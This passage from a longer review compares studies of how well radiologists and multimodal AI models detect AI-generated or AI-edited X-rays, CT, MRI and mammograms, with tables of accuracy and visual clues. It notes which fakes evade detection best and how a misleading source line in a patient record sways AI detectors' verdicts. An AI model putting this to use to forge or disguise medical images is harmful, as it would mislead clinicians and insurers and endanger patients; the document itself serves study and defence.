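Tordjman's readers came from 12 centres in six countries and ranged from residents in training to radiologists with up to 40 years of experience. Between April and August 2025 they read 264 X-rays, half of them fake, in three phases:

| Phase | Images | What the readers knew | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 from GPT-4o and 77 real, of the chest, spine and limbs | Not the purpose of the study | Rate technical quality and diagnose, then say whether anything seemed unusual |
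| 2 | The same 154 | That some were fake | Label each real or fake and rate confidence |
| 3 | 55 from RoentGen and 55 real, all of the chest | That some were fake | Label each real or fake |

The unwarned phase had to come first, because readers cannot forget a warning. Readers in that phase probably had a better chance of noticing fakes than they would on a normal working day, because half of the images were fake and rating technical quality makes a radiologist look at grain and sharpness.

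In phase 1, the radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate for both real and fake images, according to JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*. If someone slipped one of these fakes into a patient's file, the radiologist would probably diagnose a disease the patient doesn't have.

### Forty-one percent of radiologists, not of images

At the end of phase 1, the team asked the readers whether they had noticed anything unusual. Seven of the 17 (41%) replied that some images seemed to be AI-generated. Several news reports misreported this figure. MedBound Times' *AI-Generated X-Rays Fool Radiologists and Chatbots* said that unwarned radiologists identified fake images only 41% of the time. JUCM described the 41% as the share of radiologists who recognised the fakes as having poor technical quality. ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026) correctly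 reported that seven of 17 readers recognised that synthetic images were present.

A radiologist who became suspicious of a single hand X-ray could be one of the seven, and so could one who had identified all 77 fakes. The share of fakes that the readers noticed may therefore have been far below 41%. Suppose that every reader had the same small chance of catching each fake, regardless of the others. A chance of 0.7% per image would be enough for about 42% of readers to catch at least one:

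1 − 0.993⁷⁷ ≈ 0.42

This is not an estimate of the real rate, because a reader who suspects one image will look harder at the next. But it shows that the 41% is a poor guide to whether a radiologist would notice any single fake. An attacker who wants to change one patient's diagnosis needs only one fake, and a radiologist who would notice something odd among 77 fakes could easily miss just one.

The figure is also imprecise because it comes from only 17 readers. The share of similar radiologists who would notice could plausibly be between about 18% and 67%.

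It is less clear what the other ten thought. Dennstädt writes in *Radiologists & AI often fail to detect manipulated X-ray images* that they took the fakes for authentic cases, but some may instead have found an image odd and blamed the equipment. Blum reports in *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists* that 76% of the readers did not know that tools like ChatGPT could produce realistic X-rays. That is 13 of the 17, so at least three of the seven who noticed did not know this. Radiologists who have since read about the study might be quicker to suspect AI.

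### Accuracy after the warning

*Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (Hall, 2026) reports that readers in phase 2 labelled a mean of 74.8% of the 154 images correctly. The best reader labelled 92% correctly, making about 12 mistakes, and the weakest labelled 58% correctly, making about 65.

Hall also quotes Tordjman as saying that one in five AI-generated X-rays escaped detection. Given the overall accuracy, the readers would then have called about 30% of the real images fake. This split depends entirely on the quotation, because the accuracy would be the same if they had missed 30% of the fakes and called 20% of the real images fake. Blum reports that the readers were about as confident when judging fakes as when judging real images, so a radiologist's own doubts would not have been a useful sign of a fake.

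Mean accuracy on the RoentGen images was 70%. RSNA's press release gives a range of 62% to 78%, as if these were the lowest and highest individual scores. The study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*, gives the same numbers as the confidence interval for the mean. RSNA probably mistook this interval for the range of individual scores, which is usually wider.

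These results don't show that RoentGen's fakes are more convincing than GPT-4o's. The difference of five percentage points could be due to chance (p = 0.07), the RoentGen set contained only chest X-rays, and the readers saw it after practising on the other set. In the study by Wong and colleagues, another group of radiologists reached 80.1% on RoentGen images, so the choice of readers and images affects the results at least as much as the choice of generator.

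General-purpose AI has made X-rays much easier to forge, but GPT-4o's fakes were not clearly more convincing than older ones. In *DeepFake knee osteoarthritis X-rays from generative adversarial neural networks deceive medical experts* (2022), Prezja, Paloneva and colleagues showed 30 real and 30 fake knee X-rays to ten radiologists and five orthopaedic surgeons, who told them apart with a mean accuracy of 61%, well below the 75% for GPT-4o. However, the GAN only had to learn one joint, which is easier than drawing hands, spines and chests on request.

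### Experience and specialty

Tordjman and colleagues found no correlation between years of experience and accuracy, and according to JUCM, familiarity with AI did not help either. With 17 readers, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 (where 1 is perfect) to be statistically significant, so the study would probably have detected a strong effect of experience but could easily have missed a modest one.

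Musculoskeletal radiologists, who specialise in bones and joints, were significantly more accurate than the others. The GPT-4o set included many bones, and the clue readers mentioned most often was in the bone. The knee study weakly supports this pattern. Its orthopaedic surgeons were 65% accurate and its radiologists 59%, but there were only five surgeons.

Dennstädt suggests that recognising fakes is a new skill that clinical practice does not teach. The musculoskeletal result complicates this, because knowing in detail how the wall of a finger bone should look probably helps, even though twenty years of reading all kinds of scans may not.

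### Clues that an X-ray is generated

The radiologists most often mentioned bones that were too smooth, with a hard outer layer of the same thickness all along, whereas real bone is less regular. They also noticed grain that was too uniform and soft tissue that looked subtly wrong. Hall says these three clues were noted in 47%, 35% and 30% "of the cases". Those percentages are very close to eight, six and five out of 17, so they may be shares of radiologists rather than of cases, which would be the same confusion as with the 41%.

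GPT-4o tended to spread the same grain over the whole image, whereas the noise in a real X-ray varies because fewer X-rays get through the dense parts of the body. A break in a long bone usually goes through both sides of its tube-shaped wall, but in one of GPT-4o's lower legs the fracture line crossed only one side. The fracture lines were also unusually smooth and clean. Dennstädt adds that the fakes often lacked small details, such as the shadows of nail beds on the fingers or the finest blood vessels in the lungs.

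Tordjman and colleagues cautioned that these features alone may not be enough to tell real X-rays from fakes, according to Radiology Business' *Both radiologists and AI struggle to identify 'deepfake' X-rays*. A healthy young person can have a straight spine and symmetrical lungs. Clues also differ between generators. GPT-4o's images looked too perfect, whereas the radiologists in *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays* often recognised a diffusion model's fakes because the image cut off part of the lungs. They also called a real X-ray fake because of poor technique. A radiologist who has learned to distrust perfect images might trust a badly framed fake, and future versions of the generators may not make the same mistakes.

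Using an eye tracker, Wong and colleagues found that radiologists' pupils were smaller when they looked at fake chest X-rays, even when they were making diagnoses without having been warned about fakes. They interpret pupil size as an implicit marker of whether an image seems authentic. However, pupils also shrink in response to light, so the fakes may have been brighter. A study would have to match the brightness of the real and fake images to separate the two explanations.

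### Multimodal models as fake detectors

Tordjman's and Wong's teams also gave the labelling task to multimodal AI models, which accept images as well as text. Tordjman and colleagues asked each model whether an X-ray was AI-generated or authentic. The table compares the models with the radiologists who labelled the same images.

| Fakes made by | Who labelled them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Tordjman and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 85% |
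| | GPT-5 | 83% |
| | 17 radiologists | 75% |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 59% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% |
| RoentGen (Wong and colleagues) | 16 radiologists | 80% |
| | GPT 5.2 Thinking | 72% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 67% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking | 65% |
| | Grok 4.1 | 58% |
| | Llama 4 | 55% |
| | DeepSeek 3.2 | 50% |

The two OpenAI models beat the average radiologist on images made by an OpenAI model. On Tordjman's RoentGen images, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 75.5%, so part of its success may come from recognising its own style. In Wong's study, which used only 60 images, every model did worse than the radiologists. The gap between GPT 5.2 and Claude was four images, but the gap between the best and worst models is too large to be chance.

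The models' confidence did not predict their accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 4, Gemini 3 Pro rated its confidence at 3.8 on average but got a third of the images wrong. DeepSeek 3.2 averaged 3.1 and did no better than chance. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

In these tests the models had the task of detecting fake X-rays, whereas the cancer classifier in the Pittsburgh study was a diagnostic AI under attack. GPT-4o usually recognised a fake X-ray as fake (85%), while Gemini usually could not tell (56%). Neither figure measures how often a fake would lead a diagnostic AI to report a disease the patient does not have.

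Indirect evidence suggests that an AI trained on real X-rays would often see pneumonia in AI-generated ones. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) describes a classifier that learned to recognise pneumonia from chest X-rays made by Nano Banana, a Google image generator, after the researchers had cropped off watermarks and surplus background. On real X-rays it reached an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.85 when the same classifier was trained on an equal number of real images. The fakes must therefore contain much of what an AI uses to recognise pneumonia.

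The evidence on knee X-rays suggests the opposite. In *Comparing Real and ChatGPT-Generated Radiographs for Training Deep Learning Models* (2025), models trained only on ChatGPT's X-rays were poor at grading arthritis in real ones. A more direct test would run a diagnostic AI already in use on the fake X-rays and count how often it diagnoses the intended disease.

### When the accompanying text changes the verdict

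A hospital or an insurer would rarely judge an X-ray without its paperwork. *Text Over Image* (Chiu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested how a short patient record affects multimodal models' ability to spot fakes. The team used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image to change the diagnosis in real chest X-rays and skin photographs. A second AI model checked each edit and sent failures back for up to five rounds, and then a clinician reviewed the edited images. The team kept 500 edited chest X-rays of adults, 200 of children, and 500 edited skin photographs.

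Many of the models detected few of these edits from the image alone, although most were good at recognising the unaltered originals as real. The team then added a line to the record naming the image's source. When the line stated that Nano Banana had edited the image, the models' accuracy on authentic images fell by 61.1 points on average. MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, went from recognising 97.6% of the real adult chest X-rays as real with an ordinary record to recognising none.

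It is fairly reasonable to believe a record that says an image was edited by AI, and Chiu and colleagues call this case an upper-bound stress test. A forger would instead name a hospital as the source. This had a smaller effect, but it made the edited images harder to detect. Gemini 3 Flash caught 19% of the edited X-rays of children with an ordinary record and 12% when the record named a hospital.

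Telling a model to ignore the source line hardly helped. Blanking the line and asking again worked much better in cases where the line had changed the verdict. But blanking only removes the line's influence. The models still have to find the edit in the image, and many could not.

### Newer generators, with and without a real X-ray

Wang and colleagues tested two newer models, OpenAI's gpt-image-2 and Google's gemini-3-pro-image-preview. They started from 320 real X-rays of patients with pneumonia, an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) or fluid around the lung, 80 for each condition. For each patient they wrote a prompt containing the age, sex and findings from the original radiology report. Each model then made two X-rays per patient, one from the prompt alone and one from the prompt plus a normal X-ray of someone of the same sex and similar age. This produced 1,280 fakes.

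Four radiologists, with 20, 16, 13 and 4 years of experience, each labelled all 1,600 images as real or synthetic, one at a time. They did not know how many were fake. The team told them the disease and its main finding for every image, so the study measured only whether they noticed fakes.

Four fifths of the images were fake, so a reader who called every image fake would have been 80% accurate. The radiologists' raw accuracy was only 54.5%, because they tended to judge the images real. A fairer measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of fake images called fake and the share of real images called real. Random guessing would give a balanced accuracy of about 50%.

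| Generator and method | Fakes called fake | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-image-2, text only | 623 of 1,280 (48.7%) | 70.5% |
| gpt-image-2, with a real X-ray | 386 of 1,280 (30.2%) | 61.3% |
| gemini-3-pro-image-preview, text only | 813 of 1,280 (63.5%) | 78.0% |
| gemini-3-pro-image-preview, with a real X-ray | 484 of 1,280 (37.8%) | 65.1% |

Balanced accuracy can be compared with the 75% in Tordjman's study, where half the images were fake. The comparison is rough because Wang's images were all chest X-rays, while Tordjman's included the bones that gave many fakes away. The newer models' text-only results fall on either side of 75%, so they don't clearly show that fakes made from text alone had become harder to spot since GPT-4o. Starting from a real X-ray made a much larger difference than the choice of generator, probably because the real image supplies believable ribs, contrast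 and grain, and the model only has to add the disease.

Scores on the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of how much two collections of images differ, fit this explanation. Lower scores mean more similar collections. The gpt-image-2 fakes made from text scored 118 against the real diseased X-rays, and those made from a real X-ray scored 53. Two random halves of the real collection scored 43 against each other, although that figure is somewhat inflated because small collections tend to score higher.

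Collapsed lungs were the easiest fakes to spot, with 55% detected across both models and methods, compared with 39% for pneumonia. A collapsed lung appears as a thin line where the lung's edge has pulled away from the chest wall, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the models have trouble drawing it. Pneumonia appears as a hazy patch with no fixed shape, so an imprecise version can still look real.

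### What the readers saw side by side

When a reader had missed a fake made from a real X-ray, the team then showed that reader the fake again, next to a real X-ray of the same disease. The reader had to pick the fake, and guessing would be right half the time.

| Reader (years of experience) | gpt-image-2 fakes caught alone | Missed ones picked out side by side | Gemini fakes caught alone | Missed ones picked out side by side |
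|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 (20) | 130 of 320 (41%) | 98% | 148 of 320 (46%) | 97% |
| Reader 2 (16) | 95 of 320 (30%) | 92% | 98 of 320 (31%) | 91% |
| Reader 3 (13) | 146 of 320 (46%) | 72% | 178 of 320 (56%) | 69% |
| Reader 4 (4) | 15 of 320 (5%) | 61% | 60 of 320 (19%) | 78% |

Reader 1 had accepted 190 of the gpt-image-2 fakes as real but identified 187 of them in the second test. The traces were evidently visible, but Reader 1 had not considered them suspicious enough on their own. Some of the improvement may come from practice, since the readers had already seen 1,600 images, and from knowing that exactly one image in each pair was fake.

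Reader 4 caught only 15 of the gpt-image-2 fakes, and may have been unable to see the traces or may have rarely called anything fake. The side-by-side test supports the first explanation for gpt-image-2, since 61% is not far above guessing. But for the Gemini fakes, Reader 4 did better than Reader 3, so reluctance probably also played a part. Reader 4 was the least experienced, but Reader 3 caught more fakes than two colleagues with more experience, and four people are too few to establish an effect of experience.

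Wang and colleagues point out that a radiologist at work has no matching real X-ray to compare with a suspect one. The closest substitute is the same patient's earlier X-ray. This comparison is different because it can reveal changes in the body as well as an artificial texture, and the study did not test it.

### What generated X-rays reveal about edits to a real scan

The text-only fakes in both studies are entirely synthetic, so radiologists probably detect them more often than they would detect careful local edits to a real scan. Wang's results support this, since detection fell by 22 percentage points when the models had a real X-ray to work from.

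Even when they started from an existing X-ray, the models seem to have redrawn most of the picture, as Jekyll did, instead of changing one small area as CT-GAN does. On a scale where 1 means identical structure, the gpt-image-2 fakes averaged 0.68 against the X-rays they started from, and the Gemini fakes 0.61. Wang and colleagues warn that people could turn their own normal X-ray into evidence of an illness, for example to claim insurance or a disability certificate. No reader compared the fakes with the originals or with earlier X-rays, so it is unknown whether a redrawn chest would still pass as the same person's.

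RoentMod, Cooke and colleagues' editing tool for chest X-rays, comes closer to a realistic attack because it adds disease to a particular patient's image. A radiologist and a resident judged the patient's appearance realistic in 745 of 800 readings (93%). When Cooke and colleagues mixed the edits with real follow-up X-rays, the figure was 487 of 504 (97%). But a reader can find an image realistic and still identify it as fake when asked to look for fakes, so these percentages can't be converted into detection rates.

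Neither Tordjman's nor Wang's study tested lesion removal. Wang's models only added disease to normal X-rays. Someone could hide a patient's tumour by replacing the real scan with a synthetic image of a healthy chest, but that differs from erasing only the tumour. In the CT-GAN study, warned radiologists found two of 30 removals, which is still more informative about this kind of tampering than anything measured on generated X-rays.

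## Synthetic mammograms, CT and MRI judged by radiologists

Tordjman told RSNA that AI-generated CT and MRI were the "logical next step" after fake X-rays. Researchers already generate such scans, usually to train diagnostic AI where real examples are scarce or private, and they often ask radiologists whether the results look real. Their tests show how convincing fakes have become in the kinds of scan an attacker might alter, although these teams were not trying to deceive anyone. In a 2026 survey, 182 radiologists identified 75% of the fakes and found CT and MRI harder than X-rays. Radiologists do better when they can scroll through an entirely synthetic CT scan, but they often fail to recognise that a tumour inside a real scan is generated, even when they know where it is.

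### A survey of 182 radiologists

Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams, of the University of Edinburgh, published the survey in *Clinical Radiology*. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images*, the radiologists labelled 20 AI-generated and 10 real images. They correctly identified 75.0% of the fakes and 83.4% of the real images, so they mistook about 17% of the real images for fakes. The survey did not test how they would have diagnosed the images.

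EMJ's *AI Images Challenge Radiology Detection Skills* reports that Cronshaw and Williams made the fakes with Stable Diffusion v2.1, a freely available image generator, which they adapted using DreamBooth. DreamBooth is a technique for further training an existing generator on a few pictures of a new subject, paired with a text prompt, until the prompt produces similar images. Cronshaw and Williams needed only 20 to 30 examples of each kind of scan, whereas the Zurich team trained its network on 680 mammograms. Nearly all the examples showed normal anatomy, so the survey did not test whether radiologists notice fake signs of disease.

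| Type of image | Correctly identified |
|---|---|
| X-ray | 91% |
| Ultrasound | 88% |
| MRI | 77% |
| CT | 70% |

EMJ calls these figures correct classification rates, so they may include real images as well as fakes. AuntMinnie reports that the differences were not statistically significant but gives a p-value of 0.015, which is usually considered significant. The number may be a misprint, or the researchers may have used a stricter threshold because they ran several tests.

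The survey had only 30 images across four types, with just a handful of some, so one unusually convincing fake could considerably change the percentage for its type. The three most convincing fakes were all head CTs, which only 24%, 43% and 59% of the 182 radiologists identified as fake. If the overall 75% is an average across the 20 fakes, the radiologists identified the other 17 about 81% of the time. The low score for CT may therefore be mostly due to the head CTs. However, the next three most convincing fakes were also CTs, and the two after that were MRIs.

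Neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI made a difference. Radiologists who specialised in the relevant part of the body were slightly more accurate (80.7% compared with 76.9%), which fits the advantage musculoskeletal radiologists had with ChatGPT's X-rays.

### Why a CT slice may be harder than an X-ray

A hand X-ray shows every bone in the hand, so a generator could get many shapes or proportions wrong. A single slice through the head shows less anatomy that a radiologist can check. Image size may also matter, because a CT slice is usually about 512 × 512 pixels, close to what Stable Diffusion produces, while an original X-ray has millions of pixels and a generated one may lack the fine detail that radiologists expect.

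These explanations are plausible but untested, and synthetic X-rays are not always easy to recognise. In the study by Wang and colleagues, radiologists identified only 49% and 64% of the chest X-rays that two newer models generated from text. The 91% in the survey may reflect the weaknesses of an older generator trained on very few examples.

Ferreira and colleagues trained software to outline tumours using only synthetic scans, then tested it on real ones. On a scale where 1 means perfect overlap with the true outline, the software scored 0.83 for brain MRI, close to the 0.89 it reached after training on real scans. For head-and-neck CT it scored only 0.06, compared with 0.55, partly because the synthetic tumours had unnaturally sharp borders. Their synthetic MRI was therefore much closer to real scans than their synthetic CT, although radiologists in the survey found CT harder to identify.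 The MRI collection was more uniform, which made it easier to imitate, so how much the real scans vary may matter as much as the type of scanner.

### Scrolling through a whole scan

Radiologists would probably recognise more synthetic CTs if they could see every slice, as five radiologists could in the study by Ferreira and colleagues. Those readers noticed low contrast, faint vessels and anatomy that did not fit together. They also looked at the artifacts that dense material such as bone causes. These artifacts had sharper outlines in the real scans.

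Many generators produce one slice at a time, so each slice can look convincing even when the slices do not fit together as one body. An attacker replacing a patient's head CT would need a full set of matching slices, but the fake that fooled three quarters of the radiologists was a single image. Testing a single slice is more realistic for medical journals, which often print just one. Cronshaw and Williams urged journal editors and reviewers to be aware of fake images and to question any discrepancies.

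Readers can mistake real scans for synthetic ones even when they see several slices. *Lung-DDPM+* (2025) tested readers on 61 real and 61 synthetic lung CTs, shown as animations that ran through the slices containing a nodule. The readers recognised a large share of the fakes but were noticeably worse at recognising the real scans.

### Generated tumours in real CT scans

Seeing the whole scan may no longer help radiologists spot a fake when only a small part of the scan is synthetic. In *Controllable Lung Nodule Synthesis via Histogram-Regularized Latent Diffusion Models*, a diffusion model generated nodules inside real lung CTs, at positions where nodules can occur, and left the surrounding anatomy unchanged. One radiologist judged real and generated nodules first in tight crops and then in the full scans, and accuracy fell from 66% to 56%. With a single reader, the drop could be chance,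 but there is no sign that seeing the surrounding lung helped the radiologist identify the fakes.

A larger test points the same way. Wu, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *FreeTumor*, used a GAN to add tumours to healthy organs in real CT scans, and showed 13 radiologists from four hospitals 90 scans. Each scan contained one real or generated abnormality: a tumour of the liver, pancreas, kidney or lung, or lung damage from COVID-19. The team told the readers where it was, so they only had to decide whether it was real. Since half the abnormalities were fake, the published detection rates and accuracies also give the false alarm rates:

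| Readers and scans | Fakes called fake | Real abnormalities called fake | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 radiologists | 51% | 30% | 61% |
| 6 junior radiologists | 42% | 28% | 57% |
| 7 more experienced radiologists | 59% | 31% | 64% |
| All 13, pancreas only | 31% | 27% | 52% |

The radiologists did better than chance overall but were close to chance on pancreatic tumours. They noted that the convincing fakes had blurred edges and uneven density, and pressed on the surrounding organs as real tumours do. FreeTumor discards synthetic tumours that its discriminator rejects, so the radiologists probably saw only the better ones.

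Unlike in the Edinburgh survey, more experienced radiologists detected more fakes here, with hardly any more false alarms. Having seen many real tumours may help more when the task is to judge one closely. However, each group had only six or seven readers, and even the experienced group missed about four in ten fakes.

The radiologists tended to be fooled by the same tumours, so a second opinion would not have helped much. A majority vote would have caught only 17 of the 45 fakes (38%), fewer than the average radiologist caught alone, because more than half of the radiologists accepted each of the other 28 as real.

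Results were similar for smaller structures. In *CAFusion* (2025), two radiologists judged whether each of 385 lymph nodes was real or had been generated and placed in a real scan. They were 58% and 61% accurate. These studies used different generators and readers from CT-GAN, but they support its finding that a warning does not make inserted disease easy to recognise. Their readers' task was easier in one respect, because they did not have to search a whole scan for the suspicious spot.

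### Brain scans redrawn without disease

None of those tests involved removing disease. *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection* (Bercea, Wiestler and colleagues, 2025) came closer, comparing AI methods that find abnormalities in brain MRI by redrawing each scan as if the patient were healthy. The difference between the original and redrawn scans shows where the disease is.

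The generators learn only from scans of healthy brains. A diffusion model, for example, adds noise to a diseased scan until it hides the abnormality, then removes the noise and fills in healthy-looking tissue. Too little noise leaves the disease visible, and too much also changes the rest of the brain. Some newer methods first locate the suspicious area and redraw only that part, which is also how a forger might remove a lesion.

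Sixteen radiologists, 13 of them residents, each rated 180 images in random order. Thirty were real images without disease, and 30 came from each of five AI methods. They rated how real, how clear and how healthy each image looked, on scales from 1 to 5.

Overall, the real images scored only slightly higher for realism than the AI images. One diffusion method, AutoDDPM, often scored 3 or higher, and some radiologists gave certain methods higher average scores than the real images. Another method, MAE, consistently scored lowest. The three board-certified radiologists separated real from redrawn images more clearly than the residents, but three people are too few to show that this was due to experience.

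The health ratings are more relevant to lesion removal, because a forger has to make the disease disappear as well as make the image look real. A method called RA produced images that looked about as healthy as the real ones. AutoDDPM's images looked the most realistic, but it had trouble making large diseased areas look healthy.

The readers rated images knowing that some might be fake, and the exercise did not test whether they would be misled about a patient. Their ratings cannot be converted into a detection rate or a number of missed strokes. The images were single slices of 128 × 128 pixels, a quarter as many pixels as the smallest Zurich mammograms, so traces of the redrawing may have been invisible. Bercea and colleagues note that models working on single slices often fail to keep the anatomy consistent in three dimensions, which a radiologist with the full scan might notice.

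In another brain MRI test, *Generative AI for spatial tumor growth on MRI*, five experts judged an equal mix of real and generated scans of brain tumours and could barely tell them apart, with an average accuracy of 53%. They labelled 65.7% of all the images as generated. These figures imply that they detected about 69% of the generated scans but also mislabelled about 63% of the real ones.

### Two earlier tests of mammograms

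In the 2023 study *High-resolution synthesis of high-density breast mammograms*, two breast radiologists and a surgical oncologist judged 90 real mammograms of dense breasts and 90 synthetic ones that CycleGANs had made from images of fatty breasts. The three readers' mean AUC for telling real from synthetic ranged from 0.615 to 0.954, depending on the generator and the angle of the image.

The readers most easily spotted fakes from a generator trained on only 98 images, which were old digitised films from a different make of scanner. Fakes were harder to spot when the generator was trained on images from the same make of scanner as the originals, which an attacker inside a hospital could collect. For all the generators, readers recognised fakes more easily in the angled view than in the view from above, perhaps because the angled view shows more anatomy. The signs they noticed included clumps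 of glandular tissue beside the chest muscle, distorted nipples and small dark spots that looked like holes.

Individual results also varied widely. On one set of images, a radiologist reached an AUC of 0.887, while the surgical oncologist scored 0.489, about the level of guessing. The team wanted to test whether the anatomy looked right, so they had shrunk all the images to at most 532 pixels high to hide checkerboard patterns and blur. The readers would probably have caught more synthetic images at full size.

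A year later, *MAM-E* (Montoya-del-Angel, Sam-Millan and colleagues, 2024) adapted Stable Diffusion to generate mammograms from text. A radiologist with 30 years of experience rated a mix of real and synthetic mammograms from "definitely synthetic" to "definitely real", and scored an AUC of 0.49. With one reader and at most about a hundred images, the true AUC could easily be 0.6. The team had also reduced the mammograms to 512 × 512 pixels and from 65,536 possible shades of grey to 256, which removed detail that might have helped the radiologist.

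MAM-E can also insert a mass at a chosen place in a healthy mammogram, which is much closer to what an attacker would want. No radiologist evaluated these masses; the team only ran some of the images through its own lesion-classifying AI and made heatmaps of the areas that influenced the result. The AUC of 0.49 applies to wholly synthetic mammograms of healthy breasts, so it is not evidence that a radiologist would miss a fake tumour in a real mammogram.

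## What the reader studies share and where they differ

Doctors who did not expect fakes diagnosed faked disease about as often as real disease. When doctors were looking for fakes, their accuracy ranged from chance to near-perfect and was generally higher on wholly synthetic images than on edited scans. At least a third of the images in every study were fake, so none shows how radiologists would perform if fakes were rare. There is much less evidence on whether doctors and diagnostic AI make the same mistakes.

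A dash in the last column means that the team did not test a diagnostic AI on the images.

| Study | Scan | Manipulation | Readers | Fakes in set | Warned | Task | Readers' result | Diagnostic AI's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, small images | Mammogram | Cancer added or removed, whole breast redrawn | 3 radiologists | 50% | Yes | Rate cancer and label | Labelling AUC 0.48 to 0.66; mean cancer AUC 0.76 on originals, 0.70 on altered images | – |
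| Same team, larger images | Mammogram | Same | Same 3 | 50% | Yes | Same | Labelling AUC 0.92 to 0.97; mean cancer AUC 0.80 and 0.63 | – |
| Mirsky and colleagues, first trial | Lung CT | Tumour added or removed in a small cube | 3 radiologists | 75% | No | Diagnose | Wrong on 99% of additions and 90% of removals | Wrong on 100% and 87% |
| Same team, second trial | Lung CT | Same | Same 3 | 50% | Yes | Diagnose and find tampering | Wrong on 60% and 87% | No separate figures |
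| Mangaokar and colleagues, part one | Chest X-ray | Enlarged heart added, whole image redrawn | 3 doctors, not radiologists | 33% | No | Diagnose | Saw the false disease in 79% of readings | Wrong on all, by selection |
| Same team, part two | Chest X-ray | Same | Same 3 | 50% | Yes | Label | 50% accuracy | Wrong on all, by selection |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mammogram | Cancer added or removed, whole breast redrawn | 5 breast specialists | 51% | Only by the question | Label | Detected 29% to 71% before training | Wrong on 69% |
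| Tordjman and colleagues, phase 1 | X-rays of several body parts | Wholly synthetic | 17 radiologists | 50% | No | Diagnose | 7 of 17 noticed that there were fakes | – |
| Same team, phase 2 | Same | Same | Same 17 | 50% | Yes | Label | 75% accuracy | – |
| Wang and colleagues | Chest X-ray | Generated from text, with or without a real X-ray | 4 radiologists | 80% | Yes | Label | 45% detection, 7.6% false alarms | – |
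| Wu and colleagues | CT | Disease inserted into a real scan | 13 radiologists | 50% | Yes | Label | 51% detection, 30% false alarms | – |
| Cronshaw and Williams | X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI | Wholly synthetic | 182 radiologists | 67% | Yes | Label | 75% detection, 17% false alarms | – |

### Comparing like with like

A doctor can be good at finding lesions but unable to tell which are fake, so results on the two tasks need to be compared separately. In *LesionStudio* (2026), researchers inserted 30 artificial lesions into emission tomography scans, which show where a radioactive tracer collects in the body. One physician marked 26 of them as lesions, along with 29 real ones, but could not tell the two kinds apart (AUC 0.49, where 0.5 is chance).

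When readers haven't been warned about manipulation, the fairest comparison is between their diagnoses of fake disease and their diagnoses of real disease. The radiologists in the CT-GAN study diagnosed cancer in 99% of readings of scans with added tumours and 97% of readings of scans with real ones. The doctors in the Jekyll study saw an enlarged heart in 79% of readings of the fakes and 82% of readings of the real cases. The rate for fakes was probably higher in the CT-GAN study because the cancers were easier to see than the enlarged hearts, rather than because the fakes were better.

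The score for labelling is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The rates for Tordjman's study are estimates based on its overall accuracy and on Tordjman's remark, quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), that one in five fakes went undetected.

| Fakes | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays redrawn with an enlarged heart (Mangaokar) | 17% | 16% | 1 |
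| Disease inserted into CT scans (Wu) | 51% | 30% | 21 |
| X-rays generated from text and a real X-ray (Wang) | 34.0% | 7.6% | 26.4 |
| Mammograms redrawn with cancer added or removed (Zhou) | 46% | At most 17% | At least 29 |
| X-rays generated from text alone (Wang) | 56.1% | 7.6% | 48.5 |
| X-rays generated by GPT-4o (Tordjman) | About 80% | About 30% | 50 |
| Four types of synthetic scan (Cronshaw and Williams) | 75% | 17% | 58 |

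Readers scored below 30 on every kind of fake that started from a real scan, and about 50 or more on the wholly synthetic ones. The studies used different readers and scans, so the exact order of the scores means little. But the same four radiologists produced both of Wang's rows, which makes it more likely that the starting image affects the score.

The larger Zurich mammograms are an exception among the edited images, because a visible grid made them recognisable. The synthetic knee X-rays that Prezja and colleagues tested are an exception in the other direction, because they were hard to recognise, with 61% accuracy, or a score of about 22.

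### The effect of a warning

Only the CT-GAN study measured the same readers' diagnoses with and without a warning. The warning seems to have helped with added tumours but hardly at all with removed ones. The trial with the warning was small and used different scans, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

One radiologist may also account for much of the improvement after the warning. Mirsky and colleagues report that this reader, who had five years of experience, spotted a pattern that gave away several of the fakes. They saw this as a sign that education could help, but it could equally mean that a warning helps mainly those who happen to find a reliable clue.

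The other studies can't fill this gap. Tordjman's team knows how many radiologists noticed fakes before the warning, but not how many fakes each one noticed. Mangaokar's doctors made their diagnoses without a warning. They were warned before they labelled images, but did not diagnose again afterwards. Becker's readers knew from the start that a computer had modified some images.

Radiologists can fail to act on usable clues that an image is fake. In *Eyes Tell the Truth*, radiologists diagnosing chest X-rays spent almost as long on real images (28 seconds) as on synthetic ones (30 seconds). When asked to label the images as real or synthetic, they correctly identified 86% of the real X-rays and 74% of the synthetic ones. A warning probably helps most with fakes like these and least with a careful removal that leaves almost nothing to find.

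### The effect of experience

Years of experience do not reliably predict who will notice a fake. The two studies with the most readers, Tordjman's with 17 and the Edinburgh survey with 182, found no link between experience and detection. In the Pittsburgh study, the most experienced reader detected the smallest share of fakes before training.

The main exception is Wu's study, in which more experienced radiologists were better at judging tumours whose position they already knew. Specialising in the relevant part of the body also seems to help a little, based on Tordjman's X-ray results and the Edinburgh survey.

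Experience might even make radiologists more likely to believe a convincing fake. In the CT-GAN study, the more experienced radiologists rated the added tumours as more malignant. All three agreed that about a third of those tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. On the small Zurich mammograms, the reader who was best at recognising cancer in the originals was the only one whose ratings became clearly worse. This would make sense, since a good imitation of cancer should mislead people who know what cancer looks like. But each study had only three readers, so the evidence is only suggestive.

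### Added and removed disease

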